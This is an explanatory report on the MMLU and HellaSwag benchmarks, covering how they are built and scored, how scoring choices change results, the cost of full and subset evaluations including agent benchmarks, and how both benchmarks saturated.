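# The cost of saturated benchmarks, and whether smaller test sets rank language models the same way

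## How MMLU and HellaSwag are built, run and scored

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Two of the most widely used benchmarks are MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which tests general and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations.

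MMLU and HellaSwag each contain thousands of questions, and developers run them repeatedly while training a model. Both are also saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Researchers have therefore asked whether a subset of the questions, run in place of the full benchmark, would give the same scores and rank models in the same order. If so, much of the computing time spent on full runs is wasted. The answer depends in part on how a score is defined, which is less settled than it appears from the single number in a results table.

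### The questions

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built MMLU (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020) because models had matched human scores on two earlier language benchmarks within about a year of each one's release. Students collected 15,908 four-option questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination and the Graduate Record Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Five questions per subject serve as worked examples, 1,540 form a validation set for adjusting settings, and the remaining questions, about 14,000, form the test set, with at least 100 per subject.

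One of MMLU's college biology questions describes a population in which 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele. Assuming Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, what proportion of people carry the allele but should not develop the cancer? The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. The allele's frequency is the square root of 1/400, or 1/20, so the proportion of carriers is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400, which is option D.

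Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would score 89.8%. Many later comparisons treat this estimate as the human level, but nobody took the test to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile of human candidates' scores on the exams the questions came from (about 87% for the medical licensing questions) and made an educated guess where no such figure existed. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%, and the three smaller versions scored about 25%.

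HellaSwag is a year older than MMLU. It succeeded SWAG, which asked models to pick the right continuation of a video caption. BERT, a Google model from 2018, soon scored over 86% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still reached 74.8% when they removed the caption and left only the four endings. A language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had largely learned to recognise that model's style.

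For HellaSwag they kept the format and made the wrong endings harder to spot. Each question opens with a short passage, either a caption from a collection of described videos or a few sentences from the how-to site WikiHow, and the true continuation is the right answer. GPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote a large pool of false continuations. A procedure called adversarial filtering then selected among them:

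1. Split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train BERT on the larger part to tell true endings from generated ones.
3. In the smaller part, replace the false endings that BERT spots easily with others from the pool.
4. Repeat with a new split until BERT's accuracy stops falling.

Filtering against a machine can also let through false endings that happen to make sense. Crowd workers therefore read each passage with six endings, one true and five false, and the researchers replaced the false ones that workers found realistic. The researchers kept the 70,000 passages on which workers agreed most, and set aside about 10,000 each for validation and testing.

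In one example, a bearded man talks to the camera and pulls faces. The four possible endings are that he holds up a razor and begins to shave, eats on a ladder while still speaking, scrubs the floor after an appearance by way of the washer and dryer, or wipes someone's face before another man plays a flute. Random guessing again scores 25%. The largest BERT model scored 47.3%. Humans scored 95.6%, based on the majority vote of five workers per question on a sample of 200 questions from each of the two sources.

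### One question through a run

Both benchmarks give four fixed options per question so that a program can mark the answers mechanically. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out that a free-form answer can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for recognising two wordings as equivalent are the very models under test. They maintain the best-known program for mechanical marking, the LM Evaluation Harness of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI.

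For the biology question, the software first assembles a prompt that opens with a line announcing multiple choice questions about college biology. Next come the five worked examples for that subject, with their answers, to show the model what form an answer should take. The question itself follows, with its options lettered A to D, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:". Practitioners call this a five-shot prompt, and they call a prompt without examples zero-shot.

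The model returns its probabilities for the next token. The software compares those for the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer, even if some other token was more probable. This method, called log-likelihood scoring, works without the model generating any text.

HellaSwag's options are whole sentences, and in the usual set-up they carry no letters. The software attaches each ending in turn to the passage and asks how probable the model finds it. For an ending y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ after a passage x, the score is a sum:

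log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

One pass through the model gives the probability of every token in one ending, so a HellaSwag question, which has four endings, can take four passes, compared with one for an MMLU question scored by answer letter.

Summing log-probabilities tends to favor shorter endings, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and each extra token usually lowers the total. Suppose one ending has ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, and another has five, each with probability 0.3. The totals are −6.9 and −6.0, so the shorter ending scores higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −1.20, and the longer ending then scores higher.

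Dividing by the number of tokens creates a different problem, which EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains. Models split text into tokens differently, so two models that assign identical probabilities to every string can still get different scores. EleutherAI's harness instead divides by the ending's length in bytes, and reports the result (acc_norm) beside the plain version (acc). The evidence favours this kind of correction for HellaSwag. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, compared four scoring rules on 15 models, and dividing by the number of characters gave every model its highest HellaSwag score. Practice still varies. *Regret Pre-training* (2026) reports running EleutherAI's harness with default settings and dividing by tokens, but according to EleutherAI the harness does not divide by tokens, so it is hard to know which rule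 produced the paper's scores.

MMLU can also be run like HellaSwag, by hiding the options and scoring the text of each answer as a continuation. Gu and colleagues call this the cloze or completion format and show that the better choice of format depends on the model. They tracked one model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) through its training. Its lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its completion score improved from early on. After that, the lettered score climbed and the completion score levelled off. A score of 25% on lettered MMLU may therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or only that it has not learned to answer by letter. The OLMES rule is to run both formats and keep the higher score.

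Instead of using log-likelihood scoring, evaluators can have the model generate text and use a parser to find the chosen letter in it. This is often the only option, because many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal token probabilities. It also lets the model reason first. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 63.9% on MMLU with no examples in the prompt, 65.8% with five examples and 70.1% when it worked through each problem before answering.

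When a model writes out its answer, the prompt wording and sampling settings can also vary. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares how several evaluation programs run GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. One program's prompt specifies a last line of "Answer:" plus a letter, while another words the instruction differently. The default temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, is 0.5 in some programs and 1.0 in another. On this test, at least, developers' published scores agree with independent runs.

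### One model, several MMLU scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences between three programs for running MMLU: the original code from Berkeley, HELM (a benchmark collection from Stanford), and the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness.

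Their prompts differed slightly. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and the harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". Their scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM took the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary, so a model got no credit if that token wasn't the right letter, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. The harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, letter and text together. Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs and got the following accuracies, in per cent.

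| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B lost 15 points under the harness and fell behind Falcon-40B, which it had led by 8 points. The weakest models gained 7 to 10 points. Scoring whole answers narrowed the range of scores, much as the completion format does in Gu and colleagues' experiments. EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard.

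*Mind the Gap* examines how evaluation software handles the space between "Answer:" and the answer letter. The software can treat the space as the end of the prompt or as part of the answer token, and published work does both. Joining the space to the letter raised MMLU accuracy for all 15 models tested, usually by less than 2.5 points, but it changed which model ranked first. With the space in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3 to 81.9; with the space in the answer, Qwen led by 83.2 to 82.6. On a version of HellaSwag with lettered answers, the same change shifted Qwen's score by more than 11 points.

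Two models can still swap ranks depending on which version of MMLU is used. *Think Twice*, a technical report from October 2026, gives three MMLU scores for each model, all from the same harness: one with no further description, one five-shot and one in cloze form. One model scores 74.6, 76.7 and 48.0. Another scores 77.4, 71.9 and 49.2, so it leads on the first and third but trails by almost five points on the five-shot version.

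Researchers also disagree about how to average MMLU scores. Biderman and colleagues hold that the correct score pools all the questions, as the official script does, and that averaging the 57 subject scores instead can shift the result by several points. Gu and colleagues average the subject scores because they think this better reflects the range of fields, and they find that the choice rarely makes much difference. Anyone building a subset has to choose a method first, because the two methods weight large and small subjects differently.

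A subset can only reproduce the score that one particular program gives with one particular prompt. OLMES, the standard from Gu and colleagues, uses 1,000 randomly drawn questions from any benchmark with more than 1,500. They argue that differences in prompt format generally matter more than the extra precision of a full run. OLMES therefore uses 1,000 of HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions, but it makes an exception for MMLU and keeps all 14,042 questions in the released test set. The argument is good for a single model's score. It is weaker for a comparison between two models run with the same prompt, because the format then affects both scores partly in the same way and the random choice of questions matters more.

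### What the scores are used for

Public leaderboards made the two benchmarks widely known. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* says that the Open LLM Leaderboard began as an internal evaluation tool at Hugging Face and became a place where people went to find models. DeepLearning.AI's *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that it had two million unique visitors in the year before Hugging Face overhauled it in 2024. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models were by then reaching the human baseline on both MMLU and HellaSwag, and the company brought in harder tests. Stanford has run a separate MMLU leaderboard with standardised prompts since 2024, and *Position* (2026) includes it among ten benchmarks still actively maintained as of 2025.

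The second use is in the table of results that accompanies a new model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) observed that nearly every language model came with a prominent MMLU score, and that non-standard prompts sometimes made these scores difficult to compare. Developers of smaller open models still report them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares its base model (one that has not yet been trained to follow instructions) with four others of 4 to 7 billion parameters. Their MMLU scores range from 62.1 to 74.2 and their HellaSwag scores from 73.7 to 78.9, well below the ceiling on both. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) uses five-shot MMLU to compare its own small model with recent base models.

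Developers run benchmarks most often during training, where outsiders see little of the testing. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and test them to see whether training is on course or which mixture of data works better. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) counts 2,464 checkpoints in Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released for research. Evaluating all of them can cost more than the training did.

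Researchers still use the benchmarks this way in 2026, mostly on models far weaker than those that saturated them. *OPEN-1B* (2026) compares its final pretraining checkpoint, trained on 400 billion tokens, with a model of similar size trained on 4 trillion. The two score 48.6 and 67.5 on HellaSwag, but 25.9 and 26.9 on MMLU, which is close to guessing. The project ran MMLU only in the lettered format, to save computing time. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses HellaSwag to compare six ways of training models with 60 million parameters. All six score between 26.9% and 28.0%, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 0.45 points on each score, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) still uses the setup of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, with ten worked examples for HellaSwag and five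 for MMLU, to judge a method of further training.

A subset used for a release table must give a score close to the full benchmark's. To choose between two checkpoints, it only has to rank them correctly, but their scores may be a point apart or less.

### How to tell whether a subset agrees with the full benchmark

Studies of subsets divide models into source models and target models. Source models have already been run on every question, and their results help to choose the subset or to fit a formula that predicts the full score. A target model is a new one that answers only the subset. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as running the target on a small fraction of the questions, then estimating the accuracy it would have reached on all of them. To check the estimate, researchers also run the target on the full benchmark. They have to keep it out of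 the source group, because a subset fitted to a set of models will naturally suit those models.

The simplest measure of a subset's accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average difference in accuracy points between the estimated and full-benchmark scores. If four target models have full scores of 70, 68, 60 and 50, and a subset gives estimates of 69, 70, 61 and 52, the errors are 1, 2, 1 and 2 points, and their mean is 1.5.

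The subset has also put the second model ahead of the first. Kendall's tau measures this kind of disagreement between two rankings. It looks at every pair of models and counts the pairs that the rankings order differently. Leaving ties aside, with n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

tau = 1 − 2 × (swapped pairs) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four models make six pairs, so one swapped pair gives a tau of 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Among eight models, which make 28 pairs, one swapped pair gives 0.93, so comparing tau values across studies with different numbers of models takes care.

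Mean absolute error and tau can disagree about how well a subset performs. A subset of easy questions that raised every model's score by exactly five points would have a mean absolute error of 5 and a perfect tau. A subset with a very small error can still swap models whose true scores are close. A high tau can also come mainly from pairs of models so far apart that almost any set of questions would order them correctly.

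The same measures can compare the scores that different programs give Hugging Face's eight models, instead of scores on a subset and a full benchmark. HELM's scores differ from the original code's by 0.8 points on average, and the two programs rank 26 of the 28 pairs of models the same way, for a tau of 0.86. Both swapped pairs involve Falcon-7B and another model near the 25% chance level. The January 2023 harness's scores differ from the original code's by 8.1 points on average, with a tau of 0.64. Two of the five swapped pairs are at the top of the table, where the harness ranks Falcon-40B above the two largest LLaMA models.

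## What full evaluations cost, from published accounts

The cost of an evaluation is the product of five numbers:

cost = questions × prompts per question × tokens per prompt × price per token × runs

Companies charge for both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, and the written ones are several times more expensive. Most benchmarks need one prompt per question, but HellaSwag needs four, one for each possible ending. Each pass through the questions adds to the bill, whether it tests a new model, tests another checkpoint or repeats an earlier run. Published bills range from a few dollars to tens of thousands.

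### One pass through MMLU

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters that answers MMLU's 14,042 test questions by log-likelihood scoring. Assume 700 tokens per prompt, including the five worked examples. Reading a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the pass takes

14,042 × 700 × 2 × 70 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. If the software reaches 40% of that speed, the pass takes a little under one H100-hour. The model is too big for one chip, so in practice two would run for half an hour each. The pass costs just under $4 at the rental price of $3.85 an hour that *LongCapHarness* (2026) quotes.

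HellaSwag takes more compute, although it has fewer questions. Each of its 10,042 validation questions has four possible endings, which makes 40,168 prompts. With ten worked examples of about 100 tokens each, the same model would need around four H100-hours, unless the software reuses its work on the shared text for all four endings.

Written answers add much more to the cost. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens before each MMLU answer, it writes 28 million tokens, which would cost about $280 at the $10 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-5 in 2025. The cost also varies widely between models. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) lists token prices for a dozen models in May 2026. At those prices, the same output plus the prompts would cost about $18 on GPT-OSS, an open model, and about $750 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

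*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, reports an actual cost of $5.35 for its main experiment, which sent 16,564 prompts to eight models and used 9.4 million tokens, slightly fewer than the MMLU pass above. More than half of that cost was for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Running one knowledge benchmark once is therefore cheap. Using a subset of 100 MMLU questions would cut the cost of the log-likelihood run from about $4 to three cents, which hardly justifies the effort of choosing the questions. It would cut the cost of the run with written reasoning from $280 to $2, a more useful saving but still a small one for most organisations. Cost becomes a constraint when evaluators run dozens of benchmarks or test hundreds of checkpoints, and above all when a single task takes a model 100,000 tokens.

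### From single datasets to HELM

In 2016 a typical benchmark was a single dataset, such as SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. SuperGLUE combined eight tasks in 2019, and BIG-bench combined more than 200 in 2022. The first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used six datasets with about 29,000 questions, more than four fifths of them from MMLU and HellaSwag.

HELM, Stanford's collection, set out to run the same broad set of tests on every model. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) thought this was necessary because developers had each chosen their own tests. The average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios (a scenario is roughly a task with its data), and some prominent models had no dataset in common. HELM raised the coverage to 96%, with 30 models and 42 scenarios in all.

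The HELM evaluation took 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens. The average query used 698 tokens, almost the same as the figure assumed for MMLU above. The average model processed about 406 million tokens, equivalent to about 41 passes through MMLU. HELM was already using subsets, with at most 1,000 questions from each scenario. It ran each subset three times with different worked examples in the prompt, because the choice of examples can change the score.

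Liang and colleagues list the cost for each model they tested through an API (a paid online connection), from $85 for OpenAI's code-cushman-001 to $10,926 for AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo, which has 178 billion parameters. The $85 is misleading as a lower bound because code-cushman-001 answered only about a tenth as many queries as most of the others. The cheapest model with a normal workload, OpenAI's text-ada-001, cost $168. Open models, which the researchers ran themselves, took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

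Liang and colleagues report a total of $38,001 in API fees and about 19,500 GPU-hours. The individual entries in their table add up to the same number of GPU-hours, but to $43,230 in fees. The table lists $1,743 for each of four Cohere models, and the gap is exactly three times that amount, so the reported total probably includes it once instead of four times.

An April 2026 article on Hugging Face by members of the EvalEval Coalition, which studies evaluation methods, estimates the total cost of the HELM evaluation at roughly $100,000. That fits the HELM figures if a GPU-hour cost about $3. The total is a reasonable round number, though some of the hours were on old gaming cards that were much cheaper to rent, and it leaves out three private models whose owners covered the cost.

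Later suites of this kind cost less per model. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical version with 35 benchmarks, estimates $805 for GPT-4o mini and $1,806 for DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length. Updating its leaderboard for nine models would cost $11,739, or about $1,300 each. These are upper limits, calculated as if every answer ran to the maximum length. They also include the fees for a panel of language models that grades open-ended answers, which may explain why evaluating even a very cheap model costs $805.

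### Checkpoints and repetition

Testing checkpoints multiplies the number of runs. Pythia has 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, or 2,464 in total. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) warn in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than training.

The claim does not hold for MMLU alone. Pythia's models are small, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Under the assumptions above, one log-likelihood pass of MMLU on all 2,464 checkpoints would take just over 100 H100-hours and cost about $400. Small models tend to use the chips less efficiently, so the real figure might be several times higher, but it would still be a tiny part of the training cost.

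The warning is more plausible for a suite as broad as HELM, but running HELM on all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model would add only 7% to the operations used to train it. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as evaluation. For evaluation to use as many operations as training, each checkpoint would have to process 5.8 billion tokens, about 14 times the HELM average.

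The gap between evaluation and training is much narrower in chip time. Running HELM on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took 4,200 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, and used about 4% of the chips' theoretical speed. If training reached 40%, running HELM on every checkpoint at BLOOM's efficiency would take more than half as much chip time as training. With a somewhat broader suite or slower software, evaluation would take more chip time than training. Perlitz and colleagues are therefore right that this can happen, but it requires a broad suite and inefficient software.

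Current software probably reduces the computation needed for log-likelihood tests. At 40% efficiency, BLOOM's HELM run would take around 140 H100-hours instead of 4,200 A100-hours. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because some HELM scenarios require the model to write, which is slower than reading. Repeated testing is still expensive for models that reason in writing. At $280 per pass, running MMLU on 154 checkpoints would cost about $43,000, and a 100-question subset would reduce that to about $300. A team testing that many checkpoints has good reason to use a subset, provided that the subset can rank checkpoints with similar scores.

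### Why agents cost more

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A scaffold is the software that gives the model these tools and returns their results. The model rereads the record so far at every step, so the token count grows quickly.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering programming, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000 in total. On average, each attempt used 115,000 tokens and cost $1.84, compared with two cents for an MMLU question with 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

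Costs vary widely between benchmarks. ScienceAgentBench, which sets data analysis problems, averaged $13 per evaluation, while Online Mind2Web, a web browsing test, averaged more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected the evaluation to cost about $20,000.

The scaffold also affects the cost. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40% and cost $1,577, while GPT-5 with SeeAct scored 42% and cost $171. These runs differ in both model and scaffold, so they do not isolate the effect of either. Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups described by Hugging Face, provides better evidence. In that comparison, costs on identical tasks differed 33-fold.

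Agent evaluations also need more repeated runs than ordinary question sets. With log-likelihood scoring, rerunning the same prompts gives the same answers, apart from small numerical differences, but an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Hugging Face cites a drop in success rate on τ-bench, a customer service test, from 60% on a single run to 25% when success has to be consistent across eight runs. Running everything on HAL eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

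Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now lists 26,597 attempts, but the team has stopped adding new models. Hugging Face reports that the team stopped so it could work on reliability.

### How far agent benchmarks shrink

For question sets such as HELM and MMLU, researchers have reported cuts of 100-fold or more with little change in the rankings or scores. Later sections examine that evidence. Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink this much because many have only 50 to 300 tasks, and a hundredfold cut would leave at most three.

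*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested shortening agent benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning comes from item response theory (IRT), a statistical model from educational testing. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the task's information about the agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when every agent succeeds or every agent fails.

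Ndzomga applied the rule to Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and to seven HAL benchmarks. The table gives the results for the seven HAL benchmarks. Each cost is for one agent's run through a whole benchmark, and the savings are calculated on the assumption that cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost | Tasks kept | Median saving |
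|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | 95 | $189 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | 21 | $95 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | 82 | $70 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 | 4 | not used |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | $66 | $510 | 15 | $44 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | $56 | $276 | 93 | $39 |
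| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | 28 | $10 |

The median run through all seven costs about $800. With the MedHELM estimates, this suggests that a broad outside test of one model costs on the order of $1,000, or several times that for an expensive model.

Except on SciCode, the rule removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, shrinking the benchmarks by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face reports the same result as a factor of 2 to 3.5. On SciCode, only four tasks fell within the band because most were too hard for nearly every agent, and those four produced poor rankings.

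Ndzomga checked the rankings by predicting the positions of agents that had not been used to choose the tasks. In some tests these agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, and in others they came later than the agents used for selection. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.94 outside SciCode, with a worst case of 0.87.

Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.98 on Terminal-Bench, the same as the difficulty rule, and 0.94 on GAIA, against the rule's 0.95. On Online Mind2Web they averaged only 0.81, against 0.92, and the worst draw scored 0.54. So part of the saving comes from the benchmarks having more tasks than are needed to rank models. The difficulty rule mainly protects against a bad draw, which matters because an evaluator will normally draw only one subset.

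The rule works for rankings but much less well for scores. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the subset explained only 54% of the variation in full scores when a random fifth of the agents was held out, down from 90%. Ndzomga therefore recommends publishing only rankings from the shortened tests. The evaluator also has to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark first, and must choose new tasks when a jump in ability makes the old ones too easy.

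Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, find larger savings by asking a different question. They want to know how well HAL ranks the underlying models across agent tasks in general, whatever the scaffold. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. For one benchmark with n tasks and k scaffolds,

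reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + R/(nk))

Here M is the variance between models, T measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, S measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and R is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks the T and R terms but doesn't change S/k. In the HAL data, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

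Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of HAL runs cost over $47,000, while running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and reach a reliability of 0.71. These estimates are projections from a statistical model. They concern a general ranking of models, so they do not show that 14 tasks would reproduce the ranking on any one of the nine benchmarks.

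Evaluators can also shorten the attempts themselves. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses the reference answers and records of earlier agents to predict whether an agent will succeed at a task, and stops the agent partway through once the outcome is predictable. According to Hugging Face, there is no general way to shrink benchmarks that involve training a model. OpenAI's MLE-bench, for example, has 75 machine learning competitions and allows 24 hours on a GPU for each. One run takes 1,800 GPU-hours and costs about $5,500, including API fees.

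### Falling prices

All these figures could soon be out of date, because AI is getting cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games for the research group Epoch AI. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. Roodman dates the trend from 2023 in *The plunging price of thought* (2026).

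A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. At the same prices per question, the cost of a full pass through MMLU would have fallen from about $4,200 to under $6.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found annual price falls from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same model fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026, and quality-adjusted prices by about 52%. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

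These results are compatible because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu covers the whole market. Neither analysis measures exactly what an evaluator pays. Someone testing a new model cannot switch to a cheaper one with the same score. They have to pay the developer's price for however many tokens the model generates.

Those prices have moved in both directions. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-5 in September 2025. *LongCapHarness* lists rates of $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol in November 2026. The MMLU pass with 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question would have risen from $293 to about $600. Anthropic's prices fell over a similar period, and the same pass would have dropped from about $2,250 on Claude Opus 4.1 to $750 on Opus 4.7.

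The price decline is a strong reason not to worry about the cost of running old benchmarks at old levels of ability. It is a weaker reason for evaluators who test the newest models on agent tasks, which use many tokens each, a number that may still be growing. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows, from 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold two years later.

### Who is constrained

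Large developers can afford these tests. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so the whole $40,000 HAL evaluation would add less than 0.1%. A log-likelihood score for one open model on MMLU costs only a few dollars.

Academic groups and outside auditors have more trouble paying for full evaluations. OpenAI's PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500 per run. Comparing six models with three runs each would cost more than $150,000, which few university groups can spend on one set of results. A single GAIA run can cost up to $2,829, which can exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget.

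Some outside testers depend on credits from the companies whose models they test. API providers gave Liang and colleagues the credits for HELM, and Kapoor and colleagues thank OpenAI for credits to evaluate its models. Neither paper indicates that the companies had any control over the published scores, but a company can withdraw the free access an auditor relies on.

Evaluation costs also constrain teams that test many checkpoints, even when the cost per run is modest. This is especially true for small laboratories, where evaluation can take up a sizeable part of the computing budget. These laboratories are also the most likely to benefit from subsets of MMLU and HellaSwag, because their models still score well below the ceiling.

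Sharing results would help all these groups. Hugging Face argues that laboratories, academics and auditors often pay separately for the same evaluations because most publish only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition has created a common format for publishing the answers to individual questions. Ndzomga also calls for sharing detailed results, and notes that his study was possible only because HAL and Terminal-Bench publish results for each task. Most methods for choosing a subset need these detailed results from source models, so a team that cannot get them has to pay for several full runs before it can save any money.

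## How scores reached the ceiling, and what the benchmarks still measure

A subset has the same faults as the full benchmark. If the full benchmark no longer separates two models, even a perfect subset will not separate them. HellaSwag stopped separating the strongest models in 2023, and MMLU stopped about two years later.

### Top scores since 2019

The table gives leading scores in per cent. BERT's score and GPT-3's MMLU score each come from the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the score for OpenAI's o1 comes from DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a rival model. The models' own developers published the rest.

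| Date | Model | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT (largest version) | – | 47.3 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9 | 79.3 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4 | 95.3 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 95.4 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 91.8 | – |

BERT had been trained on HellaSwag's training questions, while GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were given only a few worked examples in the prompt. The best HellaSwag score then rose by 0.1 points in a year and stopped just short of the human score of 95.6%. On MMLU, Google's Gemini Ultra was the first model to pass the estimated expert level of 89.8%, in December 2023. It scored 90.0% by sampling 32 chains of reasoning per question, but only 83.7% in the usual five-shot format. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) describes MMLU as "saturated above 91%", which is roughly what o1 scored more than a year earlier.

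Developers of leading models dropped HellaSwag first. OpenAI left it out of the launch results for GPT-4o in May 2024, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later. In 2025 Anthropic replaced MMLU with a multilingual version in its launch tables. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the Chinese company DeepSeek's finished models with rivals on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) highlights results on graduate-level science, competitive programming and agent tasks.

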